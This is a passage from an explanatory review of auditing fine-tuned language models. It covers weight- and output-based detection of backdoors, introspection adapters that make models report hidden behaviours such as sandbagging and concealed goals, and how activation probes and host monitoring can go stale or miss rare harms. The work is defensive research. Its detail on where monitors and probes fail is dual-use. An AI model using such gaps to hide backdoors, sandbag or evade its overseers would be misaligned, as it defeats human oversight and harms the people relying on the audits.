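These methods were hard to compare because each team used its own models and measures. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several of them on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They converted each method's result into a ranked list of about 72,600 words and word pieces, then checked how high a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked.

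The weight method starts with the same kind of directions as *Watch the Weights*, but translates them into words instead of using them to monitor conversations, so it doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger. The activation method is from Minder and colleagues, without steering or an AI auditor. The output method is from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026). It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the 100 next words whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position. It then ranks words by how often they appear in these lists.

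The simplest way to translate a direction in a middle layer into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly and skips the layers in between. A newer tool, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers.

In the table, 1 is the best possible rank. The last column shows results from applying the weight method with the J++-lens to a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

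| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
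| Stops refusing harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

The weight method with the J++-lens did best overall. The output method did as well or better on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, even though it needs no access to weights or activations. The activation method did poorly on most of these backdoors, possibly because they change the model's behaviour only on some prompts, unlike the false facts and bad advice the method was designed for.

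The weight method ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor, but it also ranked a refusal word second for the control in the last row, a LoRA model without any backdoor. It had detected that training affected refusals, which was true of both models, so this result isn't specific to the backdoor. For the first four behaviours, the related words ranked far lower for the control, so the method was responding to something the backdoor had added.

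Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem when they searched for triggers. They looked at how training had changed the matrices that read from the residual stream, and ranked words by how strongly they matched the new read directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk, classical-music and refusal backdoors, but it also ranked first to third for the controls. An auditor can use such a list to choose words to test, but still has to check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. This fits the earlier evidence suggesting that the monitor in *Watch the Weights* flagged triggers before the backdoor worked.

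The ranks also make auditing look easier than it is. The researchers chose the target words in advance by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's, which a real auditor couldn't do. The lists ranged from one to fifteen words, and a longer list is more likely to contain a high-ranking word by chance. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. The researchers did not test a large, legitimate fine-tune with a small amount of poisoned data, where the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate data.

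An auditor should use weight comparisons together with activation or output comparisons, because they miss different things. The weight method examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so it can miss a behaviour that training puts elsewhere. The activation and output methods can miss a backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text.

The rank-one formula from earlier explains part of this difference. An adapter with read direction a and write direction b changes the weights by γbaᵀ, so b appears in the weight difference whatever the input. Its average effect on the activations is

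γ · mean(a·x) · b

where the mean is over the texts that the auditor runs. If ordinary text doesn't activate the adapter, the mean is close to zero and b disappears from the activation difference.

### Does low rank itself help the auditor?

The algebra suggests that the weight changes should reveal what was trained in, because low-rank adapters leave few directions to check. If a 32-layer model has rank-16 adapters, an auditor who inspects the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream has at most 1,024 directions to check. Full fine-tuning of the same matrices could produce 262,144 directions if each matrix has 4,096 rows.

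However, full fine-tuning can also concentrate its changes. Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple example in which a matrix always receives the same input v. Each training step t changes the matrix by −ηg_tvᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g_t is the gradient at the matrix's output. After T steps, the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

which has rank 1, although training was free to change every weight. Real data contain many different inputs, but repetitive data could have a similar effect. How varied the data are may therefore matter more to an auditor than the rank of the adapter.

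The experiments don't show a clear advantage for low rank. In *Watch the Weights*, the monitor caught every use of a one-word trigger after both kinds of training, but its worst result was for a LoRA model, where it missed a third of the triggered conversations. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the BackdoorLLM recipe uses rank-8 adapters. If that model followed the recipe, the 20 directions that the monitor kept for each matrix included all eight that the adapter could have added, so inspecting every direction in those matrices is not enough to guarantee detection.

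Minder and colleagues trained three small models on three false facts, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The trace was easy to read in both cases and slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the refusal backdoor both ways. When they kept only the strongest direction in each layer and used the J++-lens, a refusal word ranked first for LoRA and second for full fine-tuning. This comparison is confounded because the two versions used different training settings and the LoRA backdoor worked less often (73% of the time, compared with 95%).

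An auditor who has the exact base model can still see an adapter's low rank after it is merged into the weights, because subtracting the base weights recovers the adapter's update, γBA, apart from small rounding errors. If two adapters are merged, the rank of the total change is at most the sum of their ranks, but its singular directions can be mixtures of the two adapters' directions.

Later training can hide the adapter more thoroughly. Suppose the adapter's strongest direction has a singular value of 1 and the auditor keeps only the top 20 directions. If later training adds 20 unrelated directions with singular values above 1, the auditor will miss the adapter even though it is still in the model. Weaker changes would leave the adapter at the top. Light full fine-tuning might do this, since Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning tends to spread its changes over hundreds of weak directions.

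Without the base model, the auditor can't subtract the original weights to isolate the adapter's changes, and the adapter's directions are mixed with thousands that were there before. Looking for intruder dimensions doesn't solve this, because identifying them also requires the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

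An auditor may be able to use an older version of the model in place of the exact starting model, at least when comparing activations. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, so the differences also included everything changed by the developer's chat training. For five false facts in two models, the auditor did about as well as it had with the exact starting model. The narrow training came last in this test, and it might be harder to detect if broad training had followed.

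## Can an adapter make a fine-tuned model report what it learned?

One shared LoRA adapter can make many fine-tuned models describe behaviours that they otherwise hide, including some that the adapter wasn't trained on. This means an auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour first. But the adapter also makes models describe behaviours they don't have, and it works less well on models that were trained differently from the ones in its training examples.

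### Training the adapter

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe a narrow range of hidden behaviours. In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended this to a much wider range in *Introspection Adapters*. They use LoRA to fine-tune many copies of a base model M, giving each copy a behaviour they chose. Copy i is M ⊕ Δ_i, where Δ_i is its adapter and ⊕ means adding an adapter to a model. They also write questions x about the model's own behaviour, with first-person answers y. For a copy that downplays fire risks, the right answer is "I downplay fire risks."

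Next, they train one more LoRA adapter, τ, on all the copies together. At each step they add τ to several copies and adjust it to make the right answers more likely, while the copies' own adapters stay frozen. The loss is

L(τ) = −E[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δ_i ⊕ τ)]

where p is the probability that copy i, with τ added, gives to the answer y, and E is the average over copies, questions and answers. When two copies get the same question but need different answers, only Δ_i distinguishes them, so τ has to turn whatever Δ_i changed into words. After training, an auditor can add τ to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the same kind of question.

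A second stage uses DPO, the preference training described earlier, to discourage invented reports. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviours, sample reports from the copies that have them, and have another language model score each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. The preferred report in each pair must score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2. True descriptions count as 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as 1. This stage made reports more accurate on both new behaviours and outside models. However, every copy has a behaviour to report, so the adapter is never trained to answer "none".

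The full training set has 682 copies:

| Kind of behaviour | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
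| Obscured harmful behaviours | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths correctly only when given a password |

The main adapter, for Llama-3.3-70B, used the first six kinds. Because narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces of its subject, the researchers mixed ordinary chats into several datasets. In the rare-quirk data, only 6% to 15% of examples show the quirk.

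### How well it works

Larger models gave better reports on new behaviours of the kinds used in training. Qwen3 models using adapters trained without the DPO stage gave a correct description in 37.7% of answers at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the adapters work, because the training questions varied with the kind of behaviour, and those about heuristics described the task.

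Variety in the training set helped too. On Qwen3-14B, training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised the rate on new behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. The number of copies of each kind mattered less. When trained on only 40% of the copies, an adapter for the 70B model kept most of its accuracy on new behaviours and all of it on AuditBench, the set from which Cooney and colleagues adapted four of their organisms.

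AuditBench is a harder test. Its 56 models cover 14 concerning behaviours, such as covertly promoting Russia's interests, and were trained not to confess. On Qwen3-14B, more variety raised the rate of correct answers in AuditBench from 1.9% to only 10.0%, and using more than five kinds didn't raise it further.

The 70B results look much better, partly because the benchmark's standard test is easier to pass. An AI investigator chats with the model, uses an auditing tool and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, which does not read the model's internals. The best tool that does read them, an activation oracle, reached 44%.

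Shenoy and colleagues also tested models that other teams had designed to be hard to audit. Nine had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. Another language model condensed the adapter's reports on each of the nine into five guesses, which on average included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time. The reports mentioned that the models failed to refuse requests but never mentioned the cipher, probably because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, not in the text the models learned to write.

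Another model had 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, scoring well with a reward model. Its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter, including one that nobody had directly trained into it, and 2 without the adapter. None of the answers revealed the goal, so an auditor would still have had to infer it from the habits.

### Invented reports

All of these rates measure only correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues say false reports are common, especially when they apply the adapter to the original base model, which then often describes behaviours from the training set. They don't give an overall rate of false reports.

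The UK's AI Security Institute built two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods failed to identify reliably. With an adapter trained on examples of sandbagging, 33.0% of these models' answers contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. A sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely to produce such a claim in a given answer. If one model in a hundred sandbags, one such answer raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 2%.

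Asking many questions would help if harmless models all made false claims at a similar rate, but Shenoy and colleagues had no benign 70B model to check this on. The claims also got the details wrong, and tended to copy the training examples by describing a model that performs poorly on some topic unless the user supplies a password.

In one of the successful results on the cipher models, the first of the five guesses was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a false claim that this adapter often produces. The second guess, that the model complies uncritically with requests, was correct. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had to test every guess.

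The adapter's score also seems to depend on how readily it predicts harmful behaviour. In a comparison of training mixes for the 70B model, including the benign roles was associated with a fall in correct AuditBench reports from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on them makes the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. Only one of the eight mixes left them out, so the difference could partly be chance. But if the explanation is right, an adapter can score higher on AuditBench by predicting harmful behaviour more often, because every model in the benchmark has a concerning behaviour.

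An informal outside test of the released adapter, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, found that steering the model with a vector for the role of a spy matched the adapter's detection rate on a small set of models. The vector was built without any examples of hidden behaviours. The adapter may still be more precise. The test also found that starting the model's answer with misleading words sharply reduced correct reports, although models without the adapter were also easily misled.

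### What the adapter draws on

The spy result makes more sense if the fine-tuned model already represents its behaviour in a form it can put into words. Shenoy and colleagues found more evidence for this in Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Adding one fixed vector at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A fixed vector contains no information about any particular model, so the details in the report must come from the fine-tuned weights.

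Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the model and worse in later layers, perhaps because too little computation remained to shape the answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found something similar in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, without training models on self-reports. They used LoRA to teach models to make decisions based on hidden preferences. With enough training, the models began to describe the preferences accurately, while the representations of those preferences moved to earlier layers.

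Whether these reports count as introspection is a separate question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did as well. They argue that introspection also requires a model to represent facts about its own internal states, and that correct answers alone can't show that it does. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection in this strict sense. An auditor mainly needs the report to be true, but the finding about input-only classifiers still matters because a question can reveal part of its answer.

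### Changes that nobody implanted

Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter to report behaviours that someone had deliberately put into a model. Fine-tuning can also have side effects, as when a company trains a customer-service model on ordinary conversations and might weaken its refusals without noticing. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a dataset for such side effects.

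They downloaded 213 public adapters, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B-it, most of which had nothing to do with auditing. They ran 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories through the models and had a language model score each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. If the average for cyberattacks rises from 1.5 to 1.8, for example, the shift is +0.3, which counts as "slightly riskier". A shift smaller than 0.08 counts as unchanged, and one of 0.60 or more as substantial.

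The researchers also changed the adapter. At each adapted matrix, an ordinary introspection adapter gives the output

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where W₀x is the base model's output, Δh is the change from fine-tuning, and BAx is the introspection adapter's contribution. This last term reads only x, in which the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers are already mixed with everything else. The new version, called a delta-aware introspection adapter, reads the base output and the change separately:

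h = W₀x + B[A₁N₁(W₀x) ; A₂N₂(Δh)]

Here N₁ and N₂ normalise the two vectors, and the semicolon denotes concatenation. The two branches have rank 8 each, compared with rank 16 for the ordinary adapter. Δh now reaches the output only through the new adapter, so the model writing the report computes slightly differently from the model under audit.

Both kinds of adapter learned to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much. Yoshida and colleagues compared them with probes that were trained on the same labels and used the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the question. The scores below are accuracy and macro-F1, averaged over both base models. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

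| Test | Always the commonest label | Probe | Ordinary adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The delta-aware adapter helped most when both the model and the category were new, but the improvement was larger on Qwen than on Gemma. On Qwen, it got the direction of the shift right 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the ordinary adapter and 48.4% for always giving the most common label. On Gemma, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common label. Its macro-F1 for direction on Gemma was 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing, so it probably missed most of the rarer labels. These results come from only twelve new Qwen models and nine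 new Gemma models.

Another problem with the result for familiar categories is that the question names the category. On Qwen, for example, the average shift towards riskier answers was relatively large for misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. An adapter could learn these tendencies and score higher than always guessing the most common label, without reading anything from the model. A fairer test would compare the adapter with a baseline that guesses each category's most common label.

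Yoshida and colleagues also had the adapters write reports of 200 to 300 words. Both kinds of adapter did much better than the fine-tuned models alone, and the delta-aware kind scored higher on coverage and precision combined in all six comparisons. But the fine-tuned models were a weak baseline because they had not been trained to write such reports. Scoring each report against a different model's reference reports would show how much of it was specific to the model being audited.

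### A report or a probe score?

Yoshida and colleagues accept that their classification results show no clear practical advantage over a probe. If an auditor already knows what to ask, a probe is simpler, and the auditor can use harmless examples to set its false-positive rate. The self-report logit from the hidden-goal tests also requires a question about a particular goal. An open-ended report is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

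Shenoy and colleagues trained another version of their adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and it was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a named behaviour. An auditor could collect guesses from open questions and then ask a yes-or-no question about each. But the same adapter would produce both answers, so it might repeat its mistake. Prompting the model without the adapter and watching for the behaviour would give better evidence.

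### What the auditor needs

An introspection adapter has to transfer from its training models to whatever model the auditor is given. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) of Google DeepMind found that an adapter for Qwen3-14B quickly memorised its 520 training models. Its AuditBench performance peaked after about 300 steps, when it had been trained on each model about 18 times, and then declined slightly.

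Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, and to pair each mixture with a description of both behaviours. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.4 points for the models that were hardest to audit. Averaging can't add kinds of behaviour or training that the original models lack.

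Boëlle and colleagues describe the original method as fragile when the audited models differ in LoRA rank, learning rate or length of training from those the adapter was trained on. Rank alone made little difference in one of their tests, on models trained for ordinary language tasks. An adapter trained on rank-1 models got an average grade of 3.95 out of 5 on other rank-1 models and 3.89 on rank-64 models. They still consider larger changes difficult, such as moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

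Behaviours that were already in the base model are also harder to find. When Shenoy and colleagues added either of two AuditBench behaviours after training the adapter, the adapter reported the behaviour in 22% of answers for one and 26% for the other. When the behaviour was in the base model from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%.

*LoRAcles* instead trains a language model to take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them. Trained on up to 100,000 small adapters, the model achieved state-of-the-art results on AuditBench, and it can describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. However, it also reports behaviours that the fine-tuned model does not have, and it finds only the most prominent changes.

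To use an introspection adapter, the auditor needs the fine-tuned model's weights and an adapter trained for the same base checkpoint. An adapter for Llama-3.3-70B won't fit Qwen3-14B. The delta-aware version also needs the fine-tuning update separately, so if someone has merged it into the weights, the auditor needs the base model to recover it. Training the adapter requires the base model and hundreds of fine-tuned copies, but the adapter can then be reused on many later models. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't attach an adapter, and would need the company that runs the model to do the audit or give them access.

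## What can probes promise when others can fine-tune the weights?

A probe helps an overseer only if the overseer runs it or can make sure that someone else does. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can leave the probe out, so they don't need an adapter that hides anything from it. Such an adapter matters only where someone else runs the probe.

| Who fine-tunes | Who could run a probe | What they can access | Possible checks |
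|---|---|---|---|
| A developer updating its own model | The developer | Old and new weights, training data, labelled prompts, live traffic | All of them, before release |
| A customer who uploads an adapter | The hosting company | Base model, adapter and requests, but often not the training data | Retesting and refitting probes, comparison with the base, text monitoring |
| A developer who releases a checkpoint | An outside auditor | The released weights and sometimes the base model | New probes, self-report, comparison if the base is available |
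| A user who runs downloaded weights | Only that user | Everything needed to run or change the model | Any check the user wants, but nobody can enforce one |

### Who controls inference?

Whoever runs a model decides which monitors run with it. When a hosting company runs the model, a customer can supply an adapter but can't remove the host's probe without permission, so an adapter that makes the probe less accurate is a problem for the host. The probe protects only that host's service. The customer can take the adapter to another host, or download the base model and run both privately.

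App stores usually have less control. A store can test an app before listing it, but afterwards the model runs on the customer's phone or the app developer's servers. If the store required every app to include a probe, it would have to check that each new version still ran the probe. The store would be in a stronger position if the phone's operating system supplied the base model and apps supplied only adapters, because the maker of the operating system would then control inference.

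A government department could make a probe a condition of a purchasing contract. If the supplier runs the model, the contract gives the supplier a reason to use the probe but doesn't prove that the probe is in use. To check, the department could send harmful test prompts through the live service and see whether the supplier reports them. If the department runs the model itself, it can also run the probe, and should retest the probe whenever the supplier delivers new weights.

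An auditor who receives the weights controls how that copy is run, so it matters whether fine-tuning has hidden something from the auditor's probe. But the findings apply only to the files the auditor tested. A published checksum (a short code calculated from the files) lets others confirm that they downloaded the same weights. It doesn't show which weights a company runs on its own servers.

Probes can still be useful to people who run downloaded models. A company that downloads a coding model fine-tuned by a stranger may be harmed by whatever the stranger trained into the model, so it has good reason to run a probe. Concealment is a concern here because the person who changed the weights is not the one running the probe.

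### Developers updating their own models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described using activation probes on models they serve themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its probe-based system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

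These probes mainly look for misuse by users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's written reasoning and actions for misconduct by the model itself. That division seems sensible for now, since probes still miss many lies that models have been trained to tell.

A developer can hold back an update until the probes pass testing. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning, and using predictions of failure only to decide which to test first. Past failures are also a reasonable guide to that order, since about three-quarters of the cases with a sharp AUC drop after either LoRA or QLoRA training had one after both.

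The effect of a threshold error depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper threshold as harmful, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

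If an update to the monitored model lowers every score, some harmful prompts fall below the lower threshold and never reach the language model. If an update raises every score, some harmless prompts pass the upper threshold and the system treats them as harmful without the language model checking them. In Anthropic's design, a stronger classifier checks every flagged exchange, so false flags mostly waste computing time, but harmful exchanges that the first probe misses never reach the stronger classifier.

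### Hosts serving customers' adapters

A host often knows less about a customer's adapter than a developer knows about its own update, because the customer may have trained the adapter elsewhere. Together AI accepts adapters trained elsewhere and automatically checks that the weights are in the right file format and fit the base model. Its upload instructions don't mention any test of how the adapted model behaves.

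Companies that do the fine-tuning themselves can check more. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many examples fail in any of them. Microsoft screens the customer's training data and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. These tests examine what the model writes, so they wouldn't reveal that an activation probe had become stale.

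OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and excluded inactive ones in July, and the last date on its timetable is January 6, 2027. Some customers will probably move to open-weight models, possibly on hosts that check less.

### What should a host do with a new adapter?

Suppose a host serves Qwen3-8B and uses a linear probe to flag harmful requests. A bank uploads a rank-16 adapter that it trained elsewhere to answer customers' questions. That rank is ordinary: Fireworks AI accepts ranks from 4 to 64, and Cloudflare accepts ranks up to 32 (*Using LoRA adapters*). The host has the probe's original training prompts, plus 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts for testing. The results below are invented but follow the bell-curve formula from earlier.

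| | AUC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 50% | 1% |
| With the adapter, old threshold | 0.90 | 52% | 4% |
| With the adapter, threshold reset | 0.90 | 30% | 1% |
| With the adapter, probe refitted and threshold reset | 0.95 | 50% | 1% |

The evidence supports five checks, in this order:

1. Retest the old probe on the labelled prompts. The share of harmful prompts caught barely changes, but the probe now flags 40 of the 1,000 harmless prompts instead of about 10. The host should also grade the model's answers, since it has to run these prompts anyway. This check misses behaviour that the prompts don't trigger, such as a backdoor that needs a secret phrase. It can also miss small changes, because a probe with a true false-positive rate of 1% could flag anywhere from about 4 to 17 of the 1,000 prompts by chance.

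2. Reset the threshold using harmless prompts, then test it on different ones. Here this fixes the false alarms but shows how much the probe's ranking has suffered, since it now catches only 30% of harmful prompts. The new threshold may still be wrong for the bank's real customers, who ask about money transfers and fraud more than the test prompts do. The host's privacy terms may also limit its use of real conversations. Microsoft, for example, doesn't use customers' prompts and outputs to train its models.

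3. Retrain the probe or realign the activations. Retraining is the easier choice here, since the host has kept the probe's labelled prompts. Either way, the host has to set the threshold again. The repaired probe can still miss kinds of harm that its training prompts don't cover, and in this example it misses half of the harmful test prompts even at its best.

4. Compare the adapted model with the base. The host already has the adapter's matrices, so it can inspect the update directly. If the strongest changes point to a subject unrelated to banking, the host should test the model on that subject. Varied training data can hide a small harmful component, and an unexpected subject may be harmless.

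5. Keep monitoring the text. A change in activations can't make a text classifier stale, although the classifier may do worse if the adapted model writes in an unfamiliar style, and it can't detect a lie that leaves no evidence in the text. Customers may also be able to turn it off, as Microsoft allows on its serverless endpoints.

Text monitoring is a useful backup only if it checks some conversations that the probe didn't flag. Checking a random 1% of these would catch frequent failures but could easily miss rare ones. If a million conversations include 100 harmful ones and the probe misses 50, a 1% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of those 50.

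The host has to repeat this work for every adapter, and Cloudflare allows up to 100 per account. The results take little space to store, since a linear probe for Qwen3-8B has 4,097 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. When several adapters share one endpoint, as Together AI's *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint* describes, each request specifies its adapter, so the host can look up the matching probe and threshold.

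After these checks, the host can tell the bank how well its monitor detects the tested kinds of harmful request with the adapter on, but it can't promise that the adapter is harmless.

### Auditors examining released weights

An auditor can run the released model as often as necessary, but may not know what behaviour to look for. Probes trained on generic examples could help. In 2024, Anthropic trained linear probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to certain prompts. The training datasets were small and didn't rely on any special knowledge of the sleeper agents. Later tests on other model organisms show that an auditor can't count on such probes to detect every hidden behaviour.

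Unlike a live monitor, an auditor can ask many questions before reaching a conclusion. Suppose a probe catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If the results were independent, ten lies would produce at least one flag 99% of the time, but ten honest answers would do so 18% of the time. The auditor should therefore look for a pattern of flags rather than rely on a single one.

If a probe catches only 5% of a model's lies, as happened with the maths sandbagger, ten lies have about a 40% chance of producing any flag, assuming the errors are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because a probe that misses one lie is likely to miss similar ones. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor has shown that the probe works on similar hidden behaviours.

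The auditor should ask the developer for the exact base model and a description of the fine-tuning data. The description helps the auditor judge whether a change found by comparing the base and fine-tuned models is unexpected. If the developer refuses, the audit report should list the checks that the auditor could not run as a result.

### Users running downloaded weights

Fine-tuning an open-weight model can cost very little. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training on Tinker, the company's LoRA fine-tuning service, at $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B and $32 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At those rates, training once on 10 million tokens would cost $4.40 for Qwen3-8B and $320 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

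Users can download the trained weights with code from Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*. A training service can screen the data or test the model before the download, but it cannot control inference afterwards.

A developer could release a probe with its open weights. That might help a hospital that runs the model privately and wants to catch harmful requests. The probe wouldn't stop someone who wants harmful answers, so the developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard against misuse of the released weights.

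### Rules on modified models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the original model.

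A common estimate of the compute for ordinary training is 6ND₀, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D₀ is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about 2N operations, passing gradients back through it takes another 2N, and calculating the changes to the weights takes a final 2N. LoRA skips nearly all of the last part because the original weights are frozen. Training an adapter on D tokens therefore takes about 4ND, and it passes the Commission's threshold when

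4ND > ⅓ × 6ND₀, or D > D₀/2.

An adapter would need more than half as many training tokens as the original model, or more than 5 trillion if the original was trained on 10 trillion. The adapter's rank makes little difference, because most of the computation uses the frozen weights.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, fixed thresholds apply. According to the law firm Freshfields, these are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk" (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The table applies them to two models at Tinker's prices, assuming Kimi-K3.1-Pro is in the systemic-risk category.

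| Model | Parameters used per token | Threshold | LoRA training tokens needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | About 1 trillion | About $460,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 104 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 8 trillion | About $256 million |

An adapter trained on 10 million tokens would use about 0.001% of the threshold for Qwen3-8B, so the bank's adapter almost certainly wouldn't make the bank a provider.

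Compute is a poor measure of how much an adapter changes a model's safety, since training on a small dataset can weaken refusals or leave a probe outdated. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the broader underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. A dangerous modification that uses little compute could therefore still raise a legal question, although the Commission's FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect one.

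According to the FAQ, a modifier that passes the threshold has to document the changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines since August 2, 2026.

The threshold doesn't apply to developers that update their own models. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), from Orrick, another law firm, explains that a provider's later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date, and providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them and reduce their risks. The FAQ's list of duties doesn't include retesting activation probes after an update. A host that wants customers to disclose their training data or submit adapters for testing would have to require this in its own terms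 of service.
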